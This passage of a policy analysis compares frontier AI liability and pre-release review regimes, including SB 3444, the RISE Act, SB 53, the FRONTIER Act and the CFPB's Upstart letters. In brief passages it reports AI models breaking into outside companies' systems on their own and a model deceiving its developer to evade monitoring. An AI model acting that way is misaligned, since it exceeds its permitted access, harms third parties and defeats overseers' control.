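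The largest companies would have had to do little to meet these conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed the European code by August 2025, and CAISI already had testing agreements with five developers, though those agreements may not have met every condition in the bill. The European route required a developer only to agree to be bound, not to comply. Under the bill, a developer using a shortcut also counts as having complied with the whole subsection, which includes the exception for reckless harm. A court would probably read this as replacing only the publication duties, but a defence lawyer could argue that it also settled the question of recklessness.

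### OpenAI, Anthropic and the fate of the bill

OpenAI testified in favour of the bill in April. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team warned of "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and argued that state laws can help if they lead towards a federal system, according to PPC Land. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that such approaches reduce the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. These arguments support uniform reporting rules, but they don't explain why a developer that follows the rules should also be immune from lawsuits.

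Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, said that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). That slightly overstates the protection, because the bill left developers liable for reckless conduct and for smaller harms. Two law professors made more specific objections. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law typically ignores the defendant's state of mind for highly dangerous activities, so a test of intent or recklessness holds developers to a very low standard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, called the publication duties a very weak requirement in exchange for near-total protection.

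Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, which campaigned against the bill, said that 90% of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As he described it, though, the question didn't mention the conditions a company would have to meet. The bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, wrote in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief.

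In May Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate on OpenAI's behalf that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to a Transformer article reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). She said some people had taken the company's silence on the safe harbour as an endorsement. None of OpenAI's published statements from April defends the immunity, which is consistent with her account. But immunity was the bill's main effect, and OpenAI could have objected to it while testifying.

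The bill never got out of committee. The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), lists no vote, and its last entry, dated 22 May, is the bill's return to the Assignments committee. Illinois instead passed SB 315, which both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed, and the governor signed it on 6 July. It requires leading developers to publish safety frameworks and have independent auditors check each year that they follow them, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. The audits start in 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Victims can't sue under the act but may still have claims under ordinary tort law, so it falls well short of immunity.

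### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis had introduced a narrower federal version of the same bargain in June 2025. The RISE Act, *S. 2081* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors its product makes while a "learned professional" uses it to serve a client. A doctor who relied on a mistaken AI diagnosis could therefore not shift liability to the developer. The immunity would override state law, but would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

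The developer would have to publish a model card describing the training data, evaluations, limitations and safeguards, and a model specification setting out how the developer wants the model to behave. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures. It would have 30 days to update these documents after discovering a new and material failure. If it missed the deadline, it would lose its immunity only where the delay caused a later harm.

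Lummis's bill allows less secrecy than SB 3444. A developer could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to publish a written reason for each redaction. The bill's immunity is also easier to defend, because a licensed professional can check the model's answers before they affect a client and remains liable for mistakes, a safeguard that victims of a biological attack would not have.

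### California's clause and the European code

SB 53's deemed-compliance clause is much narrower than the one in SB 3444, since it covers only incident reports and offers no protection from victims' lawsuits. New York and Illinois have similar clauses, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Signatories of the EU's code get help with regulators but no immunity. Under the AI Act, they may rely on the code to demonstrate that they meet their duties until formal technical standards exist. The European Commission has promised them less paperwork and more legal certainty, and it must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A developer that refuses to sign has to prove by other means that it complies. People harmed by a model can sue a signatory as easily as a non-signatory.

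### One ambiguous result under five texts

Suppose a developer gives 40 people without scientific training a set of problems that someone making a biological weapon would have to solve. Twenty are allowed to use the model, and the other 20 only a search engine. Nine people in the first group solve the hardest problem, compared with five in the second. The best estimate is that the model raises the success rate by 20 percentage points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +49 points. The model may therefore give novices no help, or it may roughly triple their chance of success. The developer's managers decide that the result falls short of "significant" help, their own threshold, and release the model.

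The table shows what the developer would have to do with the result. Its last row is a proposal for strict liability, under which a developer pays for a catastrophe whether or not it was careless.

| Text | Must it publish the result? | May it redact? | What does omission cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | A summary, if the test was part of its protocol and it used no shortcut | Yes, without giving a reason | Possibly its immunity |
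| RISE Act | Perhaps, if its competitors publish such results | Not in the model card, as far as the text provides | Possibly its immunity for professionals' errors, which never covered an attack |
| SB 53 | A summary, if it is a large developer | Yes, but it must describe and justify the gap where it safely can | A penalty of up to $1 million; it has no immunity to lose |
| EU code | To the regulator in full; to the public in summary, if necessary | In the public version | Its standing as a compliant signatory, and possibly a fine |
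| Strict liability | No | Not applicable | Nothing; it is liable either way |

Under SB 3444, much depends on whether the experiment was part of the protocol. A test that a researcher ran out of curiosity would not have to appear in the report. If the test was part of the protocol, the developer might satisfy the bill by writing that its evaluations "found no significant help", which is accurate by its own definition but gives readers almost no information about the interval. If the developer left the test out, victims could argue that the report was defective and the immunity void, but they would first have to learn that the test existed, and a judge might dismiss their case before they saw any internal documents. A developer that had taken one of the shortcuts would not owe Illinois a report at all.

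The RISE Act requires a developer's model card to be at least as rigorous as those of its industry peers, so the developer probably has to describe its biological tests if its peers describe theirs. If they all stopped doing so, the duty would weaken for everyone. The bill also mainly addresses errors, which do not include a model giving correct instructions to a would-be attacker.

SB 53 gives the developer less room. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results when it releases a model. It can redact for reasons such as trade secrets, public safety and national security, but must keep the full version for five years. The ban on misleading statements also limits what it can write. With an interval that wide, a developer could reasonably write that it found no clear evidence of help, but not that the model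 gives no help. The exemption for good-faith statements should cover the first claim.

Signatories of the European code must send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report on the model that includes evaluation results and the reasons for considering the risks acceptable. They can't redact the version sent to the Office unless national security law requires it. Officials who saw nine successes against five could ask for a larger experiment without anyone publishing which problems the model solves. For a result like this one, reporting to the Office seems better than any of the public reports. It still depends on the developer including the experiment, since officials can't ask about it if they don't know it took place.

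### The case for immunity

The best argument for immunity is that the risk of lawsuits discourages record-keeping. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect countless court fights over AI, with "a historic paper trail to tap". If a worrying memo could later help cost a developer billions of dollars, its lawyers will advise researchers to write less down or to discuss the result by phone. A developer that expects protection as long as it documents its tests has a reason to write more down.

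Immunity also removes a risk that a company can hardly plan for. Nobody knows how likely a model is to contribute to a mass-casualty attack, or how a court would divide the blame between the attacker, the developer and whoever sold the materials. An insurer can't easily set a premium without estimates of both. Without immunity, a cautious developer might withhold a model that would do far more good than harm, while a reckless one with few assets releases something similar because it has little to lose in court.

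SB 3444 would have delivered only part of this. Recklessness generally means consciously disregarding a serious and unjustified risk, so a plaintiff has to show that the developer knew about the danger. A developer that published the 40-person experiment in full would have given plaintiffs evidence that it knew, while one that never ran the test could honestly plead ignorance. The protection was therefore weakest for the most candid developers. Legislators could fix this by barring plaintiffs from using a disclosed result to prove recklessness, but a developer could then disclose an alarming result, release the model anyway and face no claim.

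### What immunity does to testing

Weil told Politico, as PPC Land reports, that the threat of liability gives companies an incentive to worry about extreme risks. Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on more tests and safeguards to cut the chance of a $5 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. This would prevent $25 million of damage on average, so it is worth doing overall, but whether it is worthwhile for the developer depends on how much of the damage it expects to pay for.

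| Legal rule | Share of damage the developer expects to pay | Expected saving from spending $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, and the developer can pay in full | 100% | $25 million |
| Strict liability, but the developer has only $2 billion | 40% | $10 million |
| Negligence, if victims can prove carelessness 40% of the time | 40% | $10 million |
| SB 3444, if victims can prove recklessness 5% of the time | 5% | $1.25 million |

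The spending pays for itself only in the first row. The table somewhat understates the effect of negligence law, because a developer that pays for safeguards is also less likely to lose in court. It also leaves out reputation and conscience, and a company whose product had helped to kill thousands of people would face consequences beyond the lawsuits. Still, the difference between the first and last rows is large enough that the conclusion would hold under quite different guesses.

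Immunity would especially discourage follow-up testing. If the developer in the example repeated its experiment with 200 people in each group and got the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 11 and 29 points. The developer would then know that the model helps, and releasing it without better safeguards would look reckless. Under SB 3444, the developer would have been legally safer if it had stopped after the first, small experiment and reported the result in a vague sentence. The clause on similar models created the same problem, because a developer that looked closely at an updated model might find a material difference and have to publish a new report.

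### Strict liability

The Future of Life Institute has proposed nearly the reverse of SB 3444 in its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures. A frontier developer would be liable for all catastrophic harm its models cause, "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". Harm counts as catastrophic if it reaches 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, and harms can be added together over a year. If several developers contributed to a model, victims could recover full damages from any one of them. Customers, cloud providers and universities would be exempt, and a developer could not use a contract to shift the cost onto them.

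*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which stay dangerous even when people take care, and for which the law has long imposed liability without fault. It adds that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) made a similar argument after OpenAI's models broke into outside companies' systems that summer. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for one of the breaches, and a victim would have struggled to prove it much sooner.

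Those break-ins shifted the politics toward stricter rules. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Members of Congress have proposed several ways to increase liability. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them under product liability law (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AI LEAD Act* summary). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bipartisan group of senators wants criminal as well as civil liability (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

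By October strict liability was gaining support, but Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warned that it might not work, could curtail open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The worry about open models is well founded because, under the institute's bill, a developer that releases its weights would be liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe over the next five years, including those involving versions modified by others, even though it can't recall the weights or monitor their use. The worry about customers also makes sense, since a company that must pay for what its customers do with a model may prefer to provide their services itself.

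A more basic weakness, shown in the second row of the table, is that a developer with $2 billion can't pay for a $5 billion disaster, so it has no financial reason to care about the other $3 billion. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested to Politico that states require AI companies to carry insurance, which would make more money available to pay for damage and give insurers a reason to work out how large the risks are. Insurers would presumably want results like those of the 40-person experiment before setting a price.

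Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless, so a bad result from that experiment would do the developer less harm in court, and it could benefit from running the larger test. It would still have little reason to publish the results, because victims would need to prove that the model contributed to the attack, and a report showing that the model helps novices would make that easier. The institute's bill also preserves ordinary negligence claims, in which an alarming memo would be as damaging as ever. A state that wanted both better testing and public results would need to add reporting duties like those in SB 53 and audits like those in SB 315 to check for omissions.

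## Official review of AI models before release

In an official review, a government agency or a licensed private body examines the model itself or the developer's records. Under a bill like SB 3444, by contrast, a developer could earn immunity by publishing documents that no official had to check. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) tried a version of official review in 2017, when it told the lending company Upstart that it did not intend to act against Upstart's AI model, and Upstart sent the agency test results in return.

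### Upstart's lending model

Banks use Upstart's model to decide who gets a personal loan and at what interest rate. The model considers education and employment history as well as credit scores and income. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and some other characteristics. A seemingly neutral variable such as education can still disadvantage one group, and lenders were unsure how much testing they had to do to show that an AI model was lawful.

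The CFPB issued its first no-action letter to Upstart in 2017. According to the law firm Morrison & Foerster (2017), Upstart got the letter by sharing its confidential lending criteria with the agency, along with data showing that lenders who rely on credit scores underserve people with short credit histories. Mondaq's *A First Time for Everything* explains that the letter covered only the model described in the request. Upstart had to test for discrimination and hand over the underlying data if the agency asked. In *Supporting consumer-friendly innovation*, the CFPB stressed that it was not endorsing any particular variables.

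At the time, the CFPB published the no-action letters it granted but not its refusals (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB issues first no-action letter to online lender using alternative data*, 2017). Its public record was therefore skewed towards approvals, as the IRS's is.

In its application for a second letter three years later, Upstart (2020) told the CFPB that its model used more than 800 variables and had gone through nine major versions since 2014. It said the model might unjustifiably deny loans to members of protected groups, charge them more, or misjudge borrowers because of errors or biased data. It described these as potential risks of any loan product, and promised more tests for discrimination and regular reports. It had worked out these extra commitments with the agency's staff during the application process, so the public saw the result of a negotiation, as with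 many SEC letters.

In its application, the company openly described the kinds of harm the model could do, but it included no unfavourable test results in the risk section. The CFPB probably learned more from the quarterly reports it had received since 2017 under a confidential plan.

The results Upstart did publish were very good. In 2018 its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at annual interest rates 3.57 percentage points lower. In 2019 it approved 44% more, at rates 4.79 points lower. Among people with credit scores between 620 and 660, it approved more than twice as many that year as the traditional model would have.

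Upstart built the traditional model for this comparison from its own approximation of how other lenders decide. More seriously, the comparison doesn't settle whether the model discriminated. Suppose a traditional model approves 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, and a new model approves 44% more applicants from each group, raising the rates to 72% and about 43%. Both groups are better off, but the gap between them has grown from 20 points to almost 29. The lender may still need to show that there is a good business reason for the gap and that no less discriminatory model would serve it as well. According to the application, underserved groups did better than under traditional models, but that is true of both groups in this example.

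### Why Upstart gave up its letter

The CFPB granted the second letter in November 2020, on condition that Upstart notify it before making significant changes to the model. On 13 April 2022, Upstart told the agency it wanted to add a large number of variables. The agency asked for more time to review them. On 27 May, 44 days after the notice, Upstart asked the agency to shorten the letter's term so that it would expire three days later, Banking Dive reported. A company executive said Upstart needed to keep its models accurate "during a period of significant economic change".

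The CFPB treated this as a request to end the letter, and ended it in June. The CFPB (2022) noted that Upstart could now change its model without the agency's review and approval. The termination order also addressed the risk that the public had misunderstood what the letter meant, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022).

Upstart and the CFPB both had reasonable positions. A model trained in calm times can misjudge borrowers when the economy turns, and Upstart's partner banks had made 1.3 million loans in 2021, so a delay could be expensive. But the CFPB's review would have been of little use if it had approved the new variables without examining them. Upstart still had to obey the lending law after it gave up its no-action letter, so it evidently valued speed more than the letter's protection. The CFPB lost its chance to check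 the new variables before Upstart used them on applicants.

Voluntary review is therefore weakest when a company wants to make a big change quickly, which may also be when review is most useful. Upstart might have stayed in the arrangement if reviews had a short deadline for minor changes and a longer one for major changes, although adding many variables at once would probably have counted as major.

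The CFPB ended the policy behind these letters in September 2022 and adopted a new one in January 2025. The agency's leadership changed a few weeks later, so the 2025 policy may not reflect how it would treat a request today.

### Federal testing of frontier models

CAISI has renegotiated its 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The new agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

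Removing the safeguards matters because a released model will usually refuse to help with, say, a biological weapon, and testers who see only refusals can't tell whether the model is able to help. A version without safeguards shows what help a criminal could get by stealing the model or getting round its refusals.

This kind of testing gives CAISI an advantage over the IRS and the SEC. Those agencies mostly had to rely on the facts in a request, whereas CAISI can run the model and see what it does. But the developer still chooses which version to hand over, and its staff may have spent months learning where the model is dangerous. CAISI's testers can start from those findings if the staff share them, but otherwise they may spend their limited time on the wrong questions.

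On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that added a second form of review. Anthropic's decision in April to restrict its Mythos model had alarmed officials, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified measure of how good a model is at cyberattacks, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The agencies would use it to decide which models the order covers.

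Developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, who get early access to help protect critical infrastructure. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The executive order specifies that its testing framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. In early August the White House went through the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* by the consultant Goryachev (2026).

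On paper, a developer can decline the review or release its model once the 30 days are over. But if ARI is right that the administration has been blocking releases, the review is voluntary only in name, and developers have no formal decision to challenge. Keeping the cyber benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass, but also stops outsiders from checking whether the government treats similar models alike.

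### OpenAI's blueprint

The day after the order, OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed mandatory CAISI evaluations of the most capable models before release. But CAISI's job would be to evaluate models and recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments", as quoted in the commentary *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

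The Institute for Security and Technology's markup, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), objects that the requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. For example, suppose CAISI has two teams, each needs 30 days to evaluate a model, and the deadline is also 30 days. The teams can finish about 24 evaluations a year. If developers submit 36 models in a year, about 12 will reach the public without a finished evaluation. The number could be higher if submissions arrive in bunches, and a developer with something to hide could submit its model in a busy month.

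The institute also points out that the blueprint uses the term "severe risk" in its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability without defining it. The institute compares this with a US law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, nobody had settled which incidents were serious enough to report.

A deadline would prevent an understaffed agency from keeping a useful model off the market indefinitely without explanation, and would give companies a known date to plan around. Upstart's experience suggests that companies facing an open-ended wait would try hard to escape it. They couldn't leave the scheme under the blueprint, but the deadline would end their wait much as leaving would. One compromise would let a developer release the model only to vetted customers if CAISI is late, and to everyone once the evaluation is finished.

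In a later statement, OpenAI went further, at least in general terms, calling for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and for governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Somebody would need the power to enforce such standards, and the blueprint did not give CAISI that power.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. According to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), the sponsors took it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action since the House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

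The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places the heaviest duties on the biggest companies. All developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish reports and disclose incidents. A "large" developer, which has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million, must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. A "very large" developer, with at least $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion of revenue, must also hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

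| Document | Who writes it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Reviewed every year; reasons for a major change due within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | At or before the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public, with redactions |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident has happened | The Under Secretary, and state attorneys general who sign up |
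| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, unless they agree another schedule | The Under Secretary, and the same attorneys general |
| Verifier's assessment | The verification organization | At least every six months | The Under Secretary and the developer at the same time; the public gets a redacted copy |

The verifier's access is the bill's best protection against selective disclosure. A verifier can ask for unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer can set reasonable security rules, but the verifier must describe any serious limits on its access in its report. The Under Secretary receives the report when the developer does, so the company can't soften it first. The verifier still has to know what to ask for, so it could overlook an experiment that a researcher ran once and filed away, but it would be much more likely to find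 it than an official who reads only what the company sends.

The verifier applies a weaker standard. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a model is expected to bring $10 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the model passes, even if another $50 million of safeguards would halve the risk. With the same risk and only $4 billion of benefits, it would fail. On this reading, developers may accept more danger from more useful models. A verifier could give disasters extra weight, but the definition doesn't require it.

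### What developers must say, and what they may hide

A developer may redact its public reports to protect trade secrets, its safeguards, public safety or national security. It must explain each redaction and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. That goes further than California's SB 53. However, the bill is inconsistent about the yearly audits, because one clause gives officials access only to a redacted audit report, while the general rule on redactions would entitle the Under Secretary to the full text.

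The bill also prohibits a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement or giving a false impression in a transparency report. Like SB 53, it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. This exemption adds little, because a company that knows it is giving a false impression can hardly be acting in good faith. The word "knowingly" protects developers more, because a company that ran one small, ambiguous experiment on biological weapons and chose not to repeat it doesn't know that its model is dangerous.

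The rule is stricter for the response that a very large developer must send to the Under Secretary after each assessment. A material misstatement or omission in that response can bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the text does not require proof that the company knew about it.

The bill's definition of a reportable incident covers the theft of a model's weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control of a model, and a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring. It excludes deception that testers deliberately provoke. An alarming test result is not in itself a reportable incident. A developer that found that its model could help build a weapon would have to include the result in its transparency report if it released the model. If it used the model only internally, the finding should appear in the quarterly summary, but the developer writes that summary itself.

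The bill requires officials to limit who can read an incident report, but it does not bar the government from using the report against the company that filed it. It therefore lacks the limited immunity that encourages people to report aviation hazards.

### What a good assessment is worth

A favourable assessment gives the developer no legal protection. The bill leaves generally applicable state laws in place, so victims should still be able to bring ordinary negligence claims. The developer could use a favourable assessment in court as evidence that it took care, but victims could use a critical one against it, and the main findings would be public either way. In this respect the bill resembles a regular inspection more than an advance ruling.

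Developers would also gain relief from state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, names the California, New York and Illinois acts as targets. The bill would also limit federal power over developers. Officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by following the bill's procedure for emergency orders, and a developer could sue if officials didn't follow it. This would restrain the sort of informal blocking that ARI described, unless officials gave a different reason for it.

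Licensed verification organizations, however, could not be sued over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by their wilful misconduct. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand internal documents until the verifier had had a chance to get the case dismissed. A company that lost $2 billion of property would have no claim against the verifier, even if the verifier had lied. Trahan's summary does not mention this immunity.

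Without a limit on liability, there might be no verifiers. Suppose a verifier earns $10 million a year from a developer whose model has a 0.5% annual chance of causing a $5 billion disaster. If a court would hold the verifier liable for a fifth of the damage, or $1 billion, its expected cost is $5 million a year, half its fee, and a single disaster would bankrupt it. Few firms would accept that risk, and few insurers would cover it.

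But the developer hires the verifier, so a verifier with a reputation for leniency may win more business. The main check is that the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to lack acceptable safeguards. The verifier can keep its licence by showing that it spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make, which gives it a good reason to report problems in writing. Congress could keep this incentive and still let victims recover a limited sum, such as several years of fees, from a careless verifier.

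### Emergency orders and changes to the model

The bill does not require anyone's approval before a model is released, so a slow verifier or official doesn't delay a release. To stop a model, the Secretary of Commerce must issue an emergency order. A provisional order takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed if the danger remains.

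These short limits protect a developer from an official who blocks a model and then does nothing. They also require the government to assemble its case very quickly, probably with help from the verifier. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

Upstart's letter ended over a change to its model, and frontier developers change their models often. The bill handles changes better than the CFPB did, because developers can make them without waiting for permission. If a verifier concludes that a change or a newly discovered capability has invalidated its earlier favourable finding, it must send a new report within seven days. An emergency order covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer can't escape the order by retraining the model slightly.

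The duty to publish a new transparency report is less reliable. It applies to a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new risk assessment necessary. A developer could decide that no assessment is necessary and the change is therefore not substantial. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write clearer criteria. Useful criteria would refer to things an outsider can check, such as the amount of extra training, the release of the weights or a new ability to control other software.

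### Ball's private certifiers

Dean Ball's 2025 proposal also relies on private bodies, but it gives legal protection to the developers they certify, whereas the House bill protects the verifiers and not the developers.

Ball's version gives a developer a much stronger reason to cooperate, because the company has to satisfy the certifier to get a certificate. A slow certifier doesn't block useful products, since the company can still release its model without protection. But the company needs a certificate to be protected, so it has a reason to answer questions quickly.

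The scheme is optional, so a developer that expects to fail can stay out, just as Upstart left when the review became inconvenient. The threat of lawsuits puts less pressure on developers to join because victims often can't prove that a developer was careless. The developer also supplies most of the facts, and a certificate based only on favourable tests could defeat the claims of people harmed by a danger that the developer knew about. Legislators could reduce this problem by cancelling the protection whenever a developer had withheld a relevant result, as the IRS revokes a ruling when the taxpayer has left out a controlling fact. Victims would still need a way to discover the missing result.

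The certifier would also have to decide whether a certificate covers the company or a single version of a model. If it covers the company, the developer can update its models freely, but the certifier may never have examined the version that causes harm. If it covers a single version, every major update needs a new review, and the certifier faces the same difficulty the CFPB had with Upstart.

The protection would cover misuse by customers, so it would presumably not apply when a model acts on its own, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026.

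### Permission to cooperate on safety

Developers might also want advance approval for working together. If one of them discovers a dangerous capability, the others could benefit from knowing, and some researchers have suggested that they should all then pause similar work. But an agreement between competitors to delay their products can violate antitrust law even if they mean well. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding.

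The Justice Department already has a procedure for such cases. Companies describe a planned arrangement in writing, disclose the relevant facts, and ask whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The department can also investigate for itself. Its answer, called a business review letter, works much like a no-action letter. Companies have no assurance if the department doesn't answer, and if they later change the plan, the letter no longer covers what they are doing. State governments and private plaintiffs can still sue. The FRONTIER Act contains no antitrust exemption, so developers that cooperated to satisfy its requirements would face the same uncertainty.

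An agreement to share test results about biological weapons through a neutral body, with no discussion of prices or release dates, would have a good chance of approval. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A joint pause would be much harder to approve, because it would keep products off the market and could protect the leading companies from rivals.

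Precedent erosion is a clear danger here. Companies could first ask to share test results, then to agree on common thresholds, and finally to hold back any model that crosses one. Each request would go only slightly further than the last, and the customers and smaller rivals who might be harmed would have no part in the correspondence. If the government set the thresholds itself, as OpenAI now proposes, developers would have less need to agree on them privately, and outsiders would have a better chance to object.

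## Whether a developer would report its most dangerous findings

Government testers and licensed verification organizations can find some dangers themselves, but they would find more, and sooner, if developers shared what their staff had already discovered. The formula for deciding whether to request a tax ruling gives a rough idea of when a developer would share those findings.

### The formula applied to a test result

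Suppose a developer learns, just before releasing a model, that the model helps novices make a biological weapon. If the developer reports the result, there is a 60% chance that the government delays the release, which would cost the developer $400 million in revenue. If it stays silent, it loses that revenue only if outsiders discover the result and the government then objects. These figures are hypothetical because nobody has measured the real ones.

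As in the tax example, if certainty and legal protection are worth nothing and the chance of discovery is 5%, reporting pays only when the penalty for concealment exceeds 19 times the loss, or $7.6 billion in this case. If the chance of discovery is 30%, the penalty only has to exceed about 2.3 times the loss, or roughly $930 million.

Existing penalties are far smaller. Under SB 53's maximum of $1 million, the developer would gain by reporting only if the chance of discovery were above 99.7%. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day would total $365 million over a year, and the developer would then gain by reporting if the chance of discovery were above 52%.

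The developer may be able to fix the problem and release the model on time. If a new safeguard costing $40 million would satisfy the government, reporting would cost the developer at most $40 million, while a developer caught hiding the result would still lose the full $400 million. The last two columns of the table show how much certainty and protection together would have to be worth if there were no penalty.

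| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed, with no fix available | Protection needed, with no fix available | Protection needed, with a $40 million fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $7.6 billion | $228 million | $12 million |
| 30% | About $930 million | $168 million | None |

So a developer has much more reason to report a danger it can fix cheaply than one that would keep its model off the market, although a regulator most needs to hear about the second kind. The calculation leaves out conscience, reputation, and employees who refuse to keep quiet, who would make discovery more likely.

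### Not testing, changing models and harm to outsiders

Taxpayers know what they have bought or sold, even if they don't know how the law applies to it. But a developer has to run experiments to learn what its model can do, and it can avoid a bad result by not running them.

Polluters have a similar choice. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) points out that a firm needs one incentive to look for violations and another to correct them. Firms may look too little because they fear that regulators will use what they find against them. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) lists ways a discovery can get out. A disgruntled employee may tell the regulator, a loyal one may have to testify, and the firm's opponents in a lawsuit may obtain its files.

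Suppose that a developer whose model turns out to be dangerous must pay a $60 million fine if the authorities find out. The chance that they find out is 5% if the developer never tested the model and 30% if it has a bad result on file. The expected fine is then $3 million without the test and $18 million with it, so the developer lowers its expected fine by $15 million by not testing. If the government cut the fine to $10 million for developers that had tested, the expected fine would be $3 million either way.

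Pfaff and Sanchirico favour roughly this remedy, which doesn't require the firm to disclose anything. They note that a firm which finds a problem and quietly corrects it might count as a regulatory success. With AI it would be a partial success at best, because other developers may soon have models with the same capability and nobody would have warned them. A lower fine also doesn't offset the revenue a developer loses if a bad result delays its release.

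The facts also change faster in AI than in tax. A company usually asks the IRS about one transaction, but a developer may alter its model within weeks of testing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer could therefore withhold a bad result because it honestly believes the result applies only to an old version. A harmless result can also go out of date, for example when the developer connects the model to new software tools.

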